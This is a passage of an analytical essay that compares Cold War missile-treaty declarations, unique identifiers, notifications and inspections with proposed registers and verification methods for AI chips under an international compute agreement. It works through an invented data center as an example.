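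Much of the skill in drafting lay in handling awkward cases. The Dutch base at Woensdrecht had no missiles or launchers yet, but the MOU still lists it, with zeros. The Soviet Union declared 36 SS-20s "in various stages of manufacture" at its Votkinsk factory. The United States listed 15 cruise missiles in transit. The Soviet Union also listed 84 cruise missiles of a type it had tested but never deployed, all stored at Jelgava in Latvia. Where a country had no site of a given type, the MOU has the word "NONE" instead of a blank that might be an oversight, so a single photograph could prove the declaration false.

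A separate section gives technical data for each type of missile. The SS-20 was 16.49 meters long and weighed 42.7 metric tons in its launch canister. Its launcher was 16.81 meters long and 3.2 meters wide. Each side also attached photographs of its missiles and equipment. These details helped distinguish the SS-20 from the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the Soviet Union was allowed to keep and whose first stage looked similar.

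The last section lists the launchers that the treaty permitted for research rockets. The United States had 30 at 11 sites, and the Soviet Union had five at two sites. Listing them made it harder to pass off a banned launcher as a research one.

Each government also attached site diagrams showing boundaries and center coordinates. In the closing lines, each accepted responsibility for the accuracy of "only its own data". By signing, it accepted the categories and the inclusion of the other side's figures, but did not agree that those figures were true.

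### How the first figures changed

The November data were out of date before the treaty took effect. The United States had not yet decided where it would destroy its missiles, so it entered "Not determined" under elimination facilities. The British base at Molesworth was still preparing to become operational. Both countries could also lawfully build and test missiles until the treaty took effect on June 1, 1988.

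The treaty therefore required new data as of that day. The United States now declared 2,332 items and the Soviet Union 5,439, counting missiles, launchers and supporting equipment. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the American inspection agency, counts 31 American and 130 Soviet sites open to inspection.

The revisions for missiles seem to have been small. The November lists contained 2,703 missiles, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 by the 1991 deadline. The Soviet Union listed 650 SS-20s in November, while Harahan reports that it eliminated 654. The four extra missiles could easily have come off the Votkinsk production line before June.

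The list also let American intelligence agencies compare their own estimates with Soviet figures. NATO governments had publicly counted 441 SS-20s in the field in the mid-1980s, and the Soviet Union declared 405. The number in storage had been much less certain. The agencies had disagreed about it, and it was the part of the list that outsiders were least able to check. The Soviet Union declared 245 missiles in storage, 144 of them at one depot, Kolosovo.

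### What START I added

START I kept this format but set much stricter rules for presenting the information, which are in the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU*. Coordinates to the nearest minute were normally enough. If two sites of the same type lay within a minute of each other, the owner had to add seconds. If the other side still could not tell two places apart, it could ask for a clarification within 15 days.

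Site diagrams were due 30 days after signature, years before the treaty took effect. Each had to be to scale and show true north, the roads and rail entrances, and a marked reference point. The site had to fill about 80% of the page in one direction. Photographs had to be black and white, in focus, and at least 18 by 24 centimeters, with a measuring rod marked in half-meter stripes beside the object. A mobile launcher needed one photograph with its missile and one without. A diagram without a scale or a photograph without a measuring rod would have let a state comply while revealing very little.

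Under the most important rule, a diagram had to show every structure that the owner used for declared items. It also had to show every structure intended for such items and large enough to hold them, unless its entrance was too small to let them in. Before a state could redraw the boundary to leave a building out, it had to say what would happen to the building, and the two sides had to agree on the new boundary in their joint commission.

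For data centers, a rule based on size would achieve almost nothing, because a server fits through any door. Scher and colleagues concede that AI chips are harder to monitor than missiles because their function is difficult to tell from the outside. Electrical supply would be a better test. One of Site A's racks draws 130 kilowatts and holds 180 H100-equivalents, so the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 corresponds to:

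16 ÷ 180 × 130 ≈ 12 kilowatts

A diagram of Site A could be required to show every room that can power and cool at least 12 kilowatts of computers. This threshold would work reasonably well within a declared site, but it would be useless for deciding which buildings in a country need a diagram, because a great many ordinary offices and workshops can supply that much power.

### The register in the MIRI draft

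The MIRI draft requires less detail about places and more about individual objects. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would give the treaty's technical body a register of every cluster above the threshold. The register would have to include the chips' location, type and quantity, "serial or other unique identifiers where available", and the interconnects, the links that let the chips work together.

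Unlike the INF data, the register has no section for hardware in factories, in transit or in development. Scher and colleagues cover new chips in a separate article on production monitoring, under which inspectors would track each chip from the factory to its installation in a declared cluster. That could work, but chips already in a warehouse or on a ship when monitoring began would be covered only under a literal reading of the definition of a cluster. Copying the "in transit" line from the INF data would be an easy way to close the gap.

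The words "where available" are a larger weakness. They are understandable because some older or second-hand hardware may have no usable records, but a state that wanted to keep the option of cheating could claim that serial numbers were unavailable for a large share of its chips. The draft would be stronger if it required states to explain each missing number and to let inspectors attach a new one.

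Listing the largest sites within 120 days looks feasible, but completing the list, with every 17-chip cluster already moved into a declared facility, does not. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate large data centers within days or weeks. They consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. The 120-day deadline also covers moving all the smaller clusters, which they acknowledge may require new data-center capacity.

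They also discuss a staged alternative, in which states would declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. Site A, with 252,000, would be in the first group. Staging would give a cheating state more time to hide its smaller clusters, but it would quickly produce a list of the most important sites. Rivals could start checking that list while the rest of the declaration was still being compiled.

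### An entry for Site A

A government has to define "chip" for its companies before it fills in the form. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes the chip from the accelerator, which is the circuit board that holds the chip and its memory, and from the server, which is an enclosed unit of accelerators and supporting chips. A purchasing department may count boards or servers while an engineer counts chips. If each server in Site A has four chips, the site's owner could truthfully report 25,200 "units" by counting servers or 100,800 by counting chips.

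The table shows the entries for Site A and Rechitsa side by side. At Site A, the chip owner is American and the tenant is Indian, as before. A Norwegian company owns the building, and a cloud operator runs the machines. Site A's coordinates are invented.

| Field | Rechitsa, November 1, 1987 | Site A | Who holds the fact for Site A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of site | SS-20 operating base | Data center with one cluster | Building owner |
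| Center | 52°11′58″ N, 30°07′11″ E | 61°00′00″ N, 10°00′00″ E | Building owner |
| Area | Corners at 52°26′34″ N, 30°21′10″ E; 52°05′27″ N, 30°43′26″ E; 51°47′47″ N, 30°23′27″ E; 52°13′08″ N, 30°00′53″ E | Land inside the fence | Building owner |
| Main items | 6 missiles | 100,800 AI chips of one model | Chip owner |
| Associated equipment | 6 launchers, 6 launch canisters, 0 missile transporter vehicles | 25,200 servers in 1,400 racks | Cloud operator |
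| Fixed structures | 6 structures for launchers | 2 computer halls | Building owner |
| Items not in use | 0 training missiles | 0 spare, boxed or broken chips | Chip owner and cloud operator |
| Capacity | Up to 3 warheads per missile, from the technical data | 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip; 252,000 in total | Chip manufacturer |
| Serial numbers | None in the entry | 100,800, in an attached file | Chip owner and manufacturer |
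| Interconnects | No such field | One network joining all 1,400 racks | Cloud operator |
| Electrical power | No such field | 182 megawatts for the racks, before cooling | Building owner and electricity supplier |
| Owners and users | No such field; the Soviet state | Chip owner, building owner, cloud operator and tenant | Each party knows its own contracts |

The MIRI draft does not require the rows for power or for owners and users, but they are probably worth adding. The power figures serve as a cross-check, and a government needs the names to know whom to ask when something looks wrong.

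The file of serial numbers would have about 13 times as many lines as there were items in both countries' June 1988 declarations combined, which a database can easily handle. Completing the declaration is harder because no single company can fill in the whole form. The building owner knows the address and the electricity bill but may never have seen inside a server. The chip owner has the invoices but may be a finance company that leases the chips to the cloud operator and has no staff on the site. The cloud operator has the best live inventory. Only the tenant knows exactly what its programs do, which is one reason to leave the use of the chips out of the first declaration.

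A government needs a law requiring companies to provide these facts. One precedent, which Scher and colleagues point to, is the 1998 American legislation that, together with Commerce Department regulations, made private companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Passing such a law and writing the regulations could easily take longer than 120 days, so governments would have to start before the agreement took effect.

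### Europe's attempt to collect data from operators

The European Union has already tried to compile a similar register, though its purpose was to save energy. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report every year, and the first reports were due in September 2024. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024), operators give the names of the owner and the operator, the municipality, the type of data center, and the month it opened. They also report floor area, computing power demand, energy and water use, data traffic, and the capacity of their servers and storage.

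Several of these fields would be useful in a compute declaration, but none is a count of AI chips. The measure of server capacity comes from a standard server efficiency test, which may not have captured the performance of GPU-based servers, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). Reporting this measure is mandatory only for equipment installed after June 6, 2024, according to the trade association EUDCA. Location is given by municipality, which is much less precise than the coordinates of an INF base. The reporting threshold is also high by the MIRI draft's standards. A data center just under 500 kilowatts could run three of Site A's racks, or 540 H100-equivalents, without reporting.

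In the first round, only 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers reported, or 35%. The reporting rate was 73% in Germany and 50% in France, but only 15% in Ireland, a major location for data centers. Six countries supplied no usable data, including Estonia, which sent ranges instead of figures.

The 35% is not a compliance rate, because the estimated total came largely from a commercial directory and industry associations and includes an unknown number of data centers too small to have to report. About a fifth of the 770 were also below 500 kilowatts or did not state their size. The total is uncertain because no national government could supply full information on how many data centers were operating in its territory, which is more worrying than the percentage. The Soviet and American governments did not have this problem with the 161 sites on their lists.

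Every reporting data center gave a valid opening year, nearly 99% gave the floor area of their computer rooms, and 94% gave their installed computing power, but only 73% gave a valid waste-heat temperature. After checking whether the figures were plausible, the study team judged 77% of the participating data centers reliable. Some figures implied that a data center had run at full load for more hours than there are in a year, and others showed so little power per square meter that someone had probably confused the units.

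These results are mildly encouraging for a hardware list, which would mostly require stable facts rather than measurements. The reasons for missing data are less encouraging. More than half of the reporting data centers were colocation sites, where the operator provides space, power and cooling for customers' own machines. Many of these operators do not have their customers' data, and confidentiality clauses can prevent them from passing on what they do have. Site A's entry shows the same division of knowledge between operator and customer.

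Reporting was still incomplete in the second round. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), from a company that researches and certifies data centers, says that 104 Dutch data centers reported, 24 more than the year before, but estimates of the national total ranged from 184 to 289. The 27% that left out their total and computing energy use had 48% of the reported floor space, so the gaps were concentrated among large sites. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round across the EU.

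The Commission has responded by using the data more publicly. On September 21, 2026, it proposed a common rating scheme, with the first labels for individual data centers expected in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). A consultation on minimum performance standards is open until December 14, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Both measures may improve the quality of reporting, since operators whose labels depend on their figures have a reason to get them right. But they cover energy, water and heat, and will not produce an inventory of AI chips.

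A treaty register could be more complete than Europe's. Europe's scheme was new, its upload system had technical faults, and most companies give energy statistics low priority. A government that regarded the declaration as a matter of national security would press companies much harder. It would also deal with far fewer companies at the top of the range, since only 55 of the reporting data centers had more than 10 megawatts. A fairly complete list of sites the size of Site A therefore looks achievable, but Europe's results give much less reason to expect a similarly complete list that goes down to 16 H100-equivalents.

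### The American proposal of 2024

The United States came close to a rule aimed directly at AI clusters. An executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their existence, location and total computing power. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the detailed regulation, with reports every quarter. A cluster would be covered if it met two conditions:

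- its machines were connected by data-center networking of more than 300 gigabits per second;
- its theoretical maximum performance was more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

Companies would also have had to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

A threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, some 6,300 times the MIRI draft's threshold. It would have covered Site A, at 2.5 × 10^20. The department expected it to affect very few companies, so the threshold would have avoided most of Europe's difficulties with small operators and unknown sites. But a company could have owned 90,000 H100s in one cluster without reporting anything about them.

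Donald Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, so nobody knows how well American companies would have complied. The duty to report rested on an order that a new president could cancel on his first day. A treaty's declarations would need a domestic legal basis that lasts through changes of government.

### Which fields carry over

The fields for a site's name, coordinates, boundary, type of item and quantity carry over almost unchanged, because they mean much the same for Site A as for Rechitsa. The explicit zeros and the separate lines for items in transit or under construction also carry over. So do the technical data, with one agreed page for each chip model instead of each missile type. The declaration can omit deployment areas and transporter vehicles, since Site A's chips do not need to leave the building in normal use.

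Photographs and diagrams transfer less well to AI hardware. A photograph of an SS-20 helped inspectors recognize the missile, but a photograph of a server's exterior shows little about the chips inside. Diagrams are still useful if they show electrical supply and cooling instead of doors wide enough for a missile.

Interconnects, power and the chain of owners and users have no counterpart in the INF data. Interconnects will probably be the most difficult, because recabling can quickly make the entry wrong and only the cloud operator has reliable records of the changes. Power is easier to check, since the electricity supplier has its own meter.

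A government could ask each company for the facts it already has and then combine the answers. Europe's experience suggests that this would work better than sending one long form to whoever runs the building. For Site A, the building owner's 182 megawatts correspond to about 1,400 racks, the cloud operator's inventory should list 25,200 servers, and the manufacturer's sales records should list 100,800 serial numbers. If the manufacturer had delivered 110,000 chips to the site, officials would know that 9,200 were missing before the list went to another country. This would catch careless and evasive companies, but it would not stop a government from removing Site A from the list altogether.

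## Numbering individual items and reporting changes

A declaration describes a state's hardware on one day. Within a week, some entries are wrong because missiles have gone in for repair or technicians have replaced broken chips. A state that declares only totals can also cheat fairly easily. Suppose it declares 40 mobile missiles, ten at each of four bases, and secretly owns five more. When a declared missile leaves for repair, the state can replace it with a hidden one, and inspectors who visit any base will still count ten.

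The START treaties dealt with the first problem by requiring a notification for each change, and with the second by giving some weapons a unique identifier, a number or mark that distinguishes one declared item from all others of its type. Both methods could work for AI chips, but Site A alone would probably have more changes to report each year than the American and Russian long-range nuclear forces had combined.

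### What the numbers on missiles were for

START I required identifiers only for intercontinental missiles that could travel on trucks or trains. Silo-based missiles did not need them because satellites could count the silos. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines the identifier as a "non-repeating alpha-numeric production number". Each side applied identifiers to its own missiles with its own technology, so neither had to let the other attach a tag to its weapons.

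Missiles built before the treaty was signed had the number on the launch canister, the tube that stores and carries a mobile missile. Missiles built later had one number on the canister and another on the first stage, and the owner had to report which numbers belonged together. Neither number could change. Inspectors usually saw only the canister, so without the second number a state could have put an undeclared missile inside a declared canister. When workers took the missile out to destroy it, inspectors could read the number on the first stage and check that it matched the one reported for that canister.

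On other visits, an escort showed inspectors where to stand to read the number accurately. If something covered it, the owner had to copy it onto a visible surface. The inspectors then compared what they had read with the list, and a mismatch could mean several things:

- If two missiles had the same number, at least one of them was undeclared or falsely marked.
- A number that was not on the list pointed to an undeclared missile.
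- If a listed missile was absent from its base, someone had moved it without reporting the move.
- If the canister and first stage did not match, someone had exchanged the missile inside.

A typing error could produce most of the same results, so a mismatch was a reason to ask questions before accusing anyone of cheating. Identifiers made a hidden missile hard to use as a substitute, because it needed either a new number, which would not be on the list, or a copied one, which inspectors might already have read somewhere else. They did not help expose a missile that stayed hidden.

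New START extended the numbering to every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber, as the US State Department (2010) announced on the day of signature. The numbers also mattered more under New START, because Russia refused to let American monitors return to the gates of the Votkinsk missile factory, which they had watched throughout START I. Russia agreed instead to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) argued that this notice, the identifiers, the exchanged data and periodic inspections would together still reveal any militarily significant violation.

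### Deadlines for different kinds of change

START I's deadlines varied with what the other side needed to do with the information. The main ones are in the US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*:

| Event | Deadline under START I |
|---|---|
| Full update of all data | Within 30 days after the end of each six-month period |
| Most single changes to the data | Within 5 days after the change |
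| A spare missile travels between sites | Within 48 hours after the trip ends |
| A deployed mobile missile moves to a new location | At least 24 hours before departure, and again within 48 hours after arrival |
| Mobile missiles leave their bases for an exercise | Within 18 hours after the exercise begins |
| A new site opens | At least 30 days before it opens |
| A new missile factory starts deliveries | At least 90 days before the first missile leaves |
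| Planned changes to deployed forces for the year | By February 1 |

The notices were meant to explain activity that satellites would detect anyway and to help inspectors prepare, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*. The 90 days' notice for a new factory, for example, gave the other side time to prepare a permanent monitoring post at its gates. Advance notice of a missile's departure let a satellite look for it on the road. If a road-mobile missile had left its deployment area, the owner also had to report afterward where it had been, giving at least one location for every four days.

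Some rules reduced paperwork. A state had to send only one notice per event, however many entries the event changed, and it could replace certain annexes with a statement that they had not changed. A state that lost a missile in an accident had to report the approximate or assumed location and, if it knew them, the circumstances. The yearly plan was not binding, but a state that expected to exceed its planned number of any weapon type had to say so 30 days in advance.

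New START kept the six-month updates and the five-day rule, but exempted changes in warhead numbers from the five-day rule. The other notices still gave some indication of these changes. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) gives the example of a Russian submarine that enters long-term maintenance. When its missiles are removed, their warheads no longer count as deployed, so the notice about the missiles implies a drop in the deployed warhead total.

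### One missile's messages

New START had a standard form for each kind of message, and the US Department of Defense publishes the full set. Every message began with a reference such as "RNC/SOA 12-0212/9". The first letters identified the sending country ("RNC" for Russia, "ANC" for the United States), and "SOA" linked the message to the treaty. The digits gave the year (12), the message's number within that year (0212), and the form number (9).

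The table follows an imaginary Russian missile with the identifier 417. The dates and message numbers are invented, but the forms and deadlines are real.

| Event | Message | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile leaves the Votkinsk factory | RNC/SOA 12-0212/9 | At least 48 hours before | Missile type, identifier 417, the factory's name and coordinates, date of exit |
| Missile arrives at a base | RNC/SOA 12-0219/3 | Within 5 days | Reference to message 12-0212/9; one fewer missile at the factory, one more at the base; new totals; 417 listed as non-deployed |
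| Crew loads it into a launcher | RNC/SOA 12-0305/3 | Within 5 days | 417 moves from the non-deployed list to the deployed list; new totals |
| Russia decides to destroy it | RNC/SOA 21-0101/21 | At least 30 days before work begins | Identifier 417, place, planned starting date |
| Work begins | RNC/SOA 21-0148/22 | Within 5 days | Identifier 417, place, method of destruction |
| Work ends | RNC/SOA 21-0160/23 | Within 5 days | Identifier 417, completion date and, if relevant, where to view the remains |

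An American analyst could use the identifier and the references to earlier messages to reconstruct the missile's whole history and spot omissions. If missile 417 appeared at a base without a notice that it had left the factory, or if the new total was not one more than the old total, the analyst could send a message asking for clarification, and Russia had to answer. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) calls the combination of full updates and running notices a "living document".

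Washington and Moscow exchanged the messages through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) connect the calls for risk reduction that preceded the centers with confidence-building measures that Reagan proposed in 1982. The two governments agreed to set up the centers in September 1987, a few months before they signed the INF Treaty. According to the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*, the American center handled messages for 13 treaties and agreements, and its officers translated from Russian, French, German, Spanish and Italian. An exchange of chip data with China would also require translation from Chinese.

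### How many notifications the two sides sent

The published figures are running totals, so the number of notifications sent each year has to be calculated from the differences between them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, gave 1,800 notifications for the treaty's first 11 months. The Federation of American Scientists gave later totals in *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*, *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* and *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance* (2022). The last figure is from the Russian state news agency TASS.

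| Date | Notifications so far, both sides | Approximate yearly average since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 1,800 | 1,900 (since February 2011) |
| Spring 2019 | 17,516 | 2,200 |
| Spring 2020 | 19,852 | 2,300 |
| March 31, 2022 | 23,559 | 1,900 |
| February 1, 2023 | 25,311 | 2,100 |

Another published count for the last date is 25,449. By either count, the two countries together sent about 2,100 notifications a year, or just under six a day, until the exchange broke down later in 2023. The dip after spring 2020 was probably due to the pandemic, which stopped inspections and the messages that arranged them. Other notifications continued, including in the weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Notifications have an advantage over inspections because nobody has to travel.

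### Serial numbers and keys in chips

Tracking individual chips may be even more useful than tracking individual missiles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on chips rather than data centers, partly because secret data centers may be hard to find and the supply chain for chips is narrow. Another reason is that developers are getting better at splitting one training run among several sites, so a rival can learn less than before from a list of data centers about who could train a large model.

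A serial number is the closest equivalent to START I's production number. The manufacturer assigns it, and an operator's software can collect the numbers of a whole data center without anyone inspecting the racks. But someone can copy a label or alter the software that reports the number. The serial number may also belong to the circuit board rather than the chip, so it would stop tracking the chip if a repair workshop moved it to another board. A register modeled on START I's paired numbers could record which chip belongs to which board and server, so that exchanged parts would no longer match the record.

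A cryptographic key inside the chip is much harder to copy than a label. The check works in four steps:

1. During manufacture, each chip receives a secret number, its private key, which is supposed to stay inside the chip forever. The manufacturer certifies a matching public key, which anyone may know.
2. A verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip produces a short report containing the random number, its own identity and usually the version of its internal software. It signs the report, which means that it uses the private key to calculate a code that depends on every character.
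4. The verifier uses the public key to check the code. Without the private key, nobody could have produced a valid one.

The random number prevents an operator from recording a genuine answer and replaying it after the chip is gone. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have been able to produce such signed reports since the H100. A valid signature shows that someone has access to the key at that moment, but not where the chip is.

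### Estimating location from signal delay

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. In a vacuum, light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, which gives:

maximum distance = 300 kilometers × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Site A's invented coordinates are about 130 kilometers from Oslo. If a chip declared there responds to a server in Oslo after 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometers of the server. That rules out Russia and China, but not Stockholm or Copenhagen. Light travels a third slower in ordinary optical fiber, which would reduce the limit to 400 kilometers, but a careful verifier would not rely on the lower limit because a cheating state could use a faster radio link. More servers in other cities would narrow the area further.

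With this method, an operator can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make the signal arrive early to make the chip seem closer. The method is too coarse to confirm Site A's coordinates or to detect that chips have been moved to a warehouse in the next town. For a compute declaration, it could confirm which region a chip is in, but inspectors would still have to confirm the building. Some governments may prefer a check this imprecise because it needs no access to the site and reveals less about it.

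The main weakness, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is the private key. If someone extracts it, another device near the verifier's server can answer for the chip while the chip is elsewhere. The risk is serious when the owner is a government that holds the hardware for years. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted the keys that some Intel processors use to sign similar reports.

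A more ordinary problem is that a chip cannot respond if it is broken, unplugged or still in its box. An agreement would therefore need a limit on how long a chip may go without responding before someone must inspect it in person.

Scher and colleagues use an outside estimate that it would take two to five years to develop better protection mechanisms, ones that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat secretly. They were not aware of significant progress when they published their draft in November 2025. They think adding such mechanisms to existing hardware could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

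### Location software and the Chip Security Act

The first practical steps had the narrower purpose of keeping American chips out of places where US export controls forbid them. In December 2025 NVIDIA confirmed that it had built software that estimates a GPU's location from the delay in communicating with the company's servers. NVIDIA planned to offer the software first for its Blackwell chips, as part of a service that monitors the condition of a customer's GPUs. Customers choose whether to install it.

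Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips subject to export controls to have a location-verification mechanism before export, starting 180 days after enactment. License holders would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its licensed location or had been tampered with.

Neither measure comes close to a treaty notification. A state that wanted to hide chips would not install optional software. The bill's requirement applies to exports, so it could cover Site A in Norway but not an identical data center in Virginia. Both measures send information to an American company or the American government, and a Chinese official would have no reason to believe it. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which NVIDIA denied. A treaty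 between the two countries would probably need a mechanism whose design both could examine, timing servers that each controlled, and equivalents for Chinese-made chips.

### The MIRI draft's rules for changes

The MIRI draft does not depend on such mechanisms at first. Each state would submit an updated register at least every 90 days, twice as often as under New START. It would also have to give the treaty's technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, within a country or across a border. The technical body would have to approve the transfer before it began, and inspectors could watch. In an emergency, the state could move the chips first and report as soon as practicable.

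Requiring approval departs sharply from the missile treaties. Russia had to tell the United States that a missile was leaving Votkinsk, but it did not need permission. Scher and colleagues soften the rule by presuming that sales and transfers among treaty members will be approved, but either the United States or China could still use its veto to hold up a delivery to the other's data centers. A right to be notified of transfers and to observe them would give most of the benefit with less room for obstruction, at least between two declared sites.

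The draft has no general equivalent of the five-day rule for changes that happen between registers. Recabling two clusters into one is not a transfer, so a state could leave it unreported for up to 90 days. The same seems to be true of losses from theft or fire. Requiring notice within five days of unplanned losses and changes to a cluster's network would fill this gap with few extra reports, since both should be rare.

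Broken chips would come off the register through certified destruction, which would have to follow an approved method under supervision. Nobody could salvage or resell parts without permission. Without these rules, someone could report working chips as broken and send them to a secret site. A damaged board may also contain chips that still work.

New START had a similar procedure, but for far fewer objects. According to the US State Department, the United States eliminated six Minuteman III missiles and the first stages of eight Trident II missiles in 2024, 14 items in total. Many of the results were also visible to satellites, and some methods of destroying a missile required leaving the remains in the open for 60 days. But satellites cannot see a crushed chip, so somebody has to witness the crushing or check the remains.

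### How many changes Site A would have

If 5% of Site A's chips need replacing each year, that is:

100,800 × 0.05 = 5,040 chips a year, or about 14 a day

Site A would therefore have as many chips to destroy each day as the United States had missiles and missile stages in 2024.

The 5% is only an assumption, and published figures suggest that it may be low. Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model in 2024, on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. There were 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. If each of these faults had required a new chip, the yearly rates would be:

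- faulty GPUs only: 148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 6.1%
- with memory faults: 220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9.1%

These are rough substitutes for a replacement rate. Technicians can sometimes restart a GPU that has interrupted a job instead of replacing it, and Site A's newer chips may be more or less reliable than H100s. And if the operator replaces a whole server each time one of its four chips fails, each failure removes four identifiers from the list and adds four new ones.

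| Assumption for Site A | Chips replaced a year | Chips a day | Compared with all New START notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,040 | 14 | 2.4 times |
| 6.1%, faulty GPUs | About 6,200 | 17 | 2.9 times |
| 9.1%, with memory faults | About 9,100 | 25 | 4.3 times |
| 9.1%, replacing four chips each time | About 36,600 | 100 | 17 times |

At one notice per chip, a single data center would generate notices at more than twice the rate of the whole treaty, even on the lowest estimate. In five years, Site A would generate nearly as many as the United States and Russia exchanged in 12.

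Upgrades would add even more changes, an average of 17,000 to 20,000 chip replacements a year if the operator replaces all its chips every five or six years. But upgrades are easier to report than failures because the operator plans them months ahead and the chips arrive in a few large deliveries.

The 14-day rule would matter little to an operator that wants to repair servers the same day if it kept declared spares on the site. At about 14 failures a day, a two-week supply is about 193 chips, or 0.2% of Site A's total. Storing the broken chips would be harder. If officials certified their destruction every 90 days, about 1,240 would accumulate between visits. Because broken chips still count as working, these would amount to 3,100 H100-equivalents, nearly 200 times the draft's threshold for a cluster. They would need a separate locked room and a separate entry in the register.

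### Single notices, batches or a capacity threshold

**Single notices** follow New START most closely. A message for each of Site A's replacements needs only two serial numbers, a rack position and a date, and software could check it against the register in a fraction of a second. Errors would take longer to deal with. If 1% of 5,040 notices contained a wrong digit, officials would have about one false alarm a week from Site A alone. With a hundred such sites, they would have 14 a day and might stop taking them seriously.

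**Batched reports** would list every replacement in, say, the past month. New START provides some precedent. One message could report several items, and the form for completed eliminations had a field for items that a state was accumulating for joint inspection. Site A would send 12 reports a year, each with about 420 replacements. The operator could correct typing errors before sending a report. The disadvantage is the delay. By the time a report arrived, some of its 420 chips (1,050 H100-equivalents in total) could have been somewhere else for weeks.

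**A capacity threshold** would produce the fewest messages. A state would report only when a site's total changed by more than a set amount, perhaps 1%. For Site A that is 2,520 H100-equivalents, or 1,008 chips. But a state could then remove 1,000 working chips without a notice, enough for a secret cluster more than 150 times the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Lowering the trigger to 16 H100-equivalents would make messages frequent, because seven chips would exceed it and Site A replaces that many every half day.

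Basing reports on the net change in capacity would avoid so many messages, but it would miss the most obvious way to cheat. An operator could replace a working chip with a broken one and send the working one elsewhere. Because broken chips count as working, the site's declared capacity would stay at 252,000 H100-equivalents. Someone could detect the swap only by checking a record of individual identifiers.

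The best arrangement is probably a mix of rules, like START I's mix of deadlines. Chips that leave the site should be listed individually and reported in advance, because diversion becomes possible when they leave. Replacements from declared spares can be reported in a monthly batch, provided the broken chips stay on site until they are destroyed. A capacity threshold suits inherently large changes, such as adding a computer hall or joining a second cluster to the first.

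For Site A, this might mean 40 routine messages a year: 12 monthly batches, four full registers, 12 notices of incoming spares and 12 of broken chips leaving for destruction. Fifty sites of the same size would send about 2,000, close to New START's yearly traffic, although each message would contain hundreds of serial numbers instead of one or two. Smaller clusters would have to send more messages per chip, because a company with 20 chips would still file four full registers a year, as Site A would.

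## Inspecting the declared sites

The state that writes the list also sends the notifications that update it, so the missile treaties let each side send inspectors to the listed sites. Early visits, called baseline inspections, checked a state's first declaration, and later visits checked the updates. Most of the procedure would work at a data center, but inspectors would learn less there, because counting chips does not show what they compute.

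### The first visit, to Rechitsa

The INF Treaty required baseline inspections between 30 and 90 days after it took effect, which meant July and August 1988. The United States prepared 20 teams of up to ten people, including Russian linguists and missile specialists. Both countries held practice inspections beforehand.

The first American visit was to Rechitsa, the SS-20 base that had declared six missiles the previous November. Harahan describes the steps:

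1. The United States told Moscow, at least 16 hours ahead, when the team would land and who was on it, but not where it was going.
2. Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley's team landed in Moscow on the morning of July 1. After a compulsory wait of at least four hours, Kelley named Rechitsa.
3. The Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get the team to the base, which they did by plane and bus.
4. The base commander gave a briefing of about an hour, with a diagram that showed where the missiles, launchers and equipment were and how many there were of each.
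5. The inspection began at 4:01 a.m. local time on July 2. It could have lasted 24 hours, but Kelley ended it after about eight.
6. Kelley and the Soviet escort leader signed two copies of a report in English and Russian.

The nine-hour limit made the inspections a surprise. Until Kelley named the base, Soviet officials knew only that inspectors had arrived, so every base a team could reach from Moscow had to match its entry. Nine hours left little time to hide launchers nearly 17 meters long, especially if a satellite might be overhead.

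Inspectors could enter any building, open any vehicle or container and look under any cover if the space was large enough to hold a treaty item. They recorded the type of inspection, the site and the number of each item in their report, but did not judge compliance. Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist who took part in 34 inspections, told Harahan that she had expected more formality and that the Soviet hosts went out of their way to show they were complying. This cooperation probably helped the teams work quickly.

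### The results of 1988

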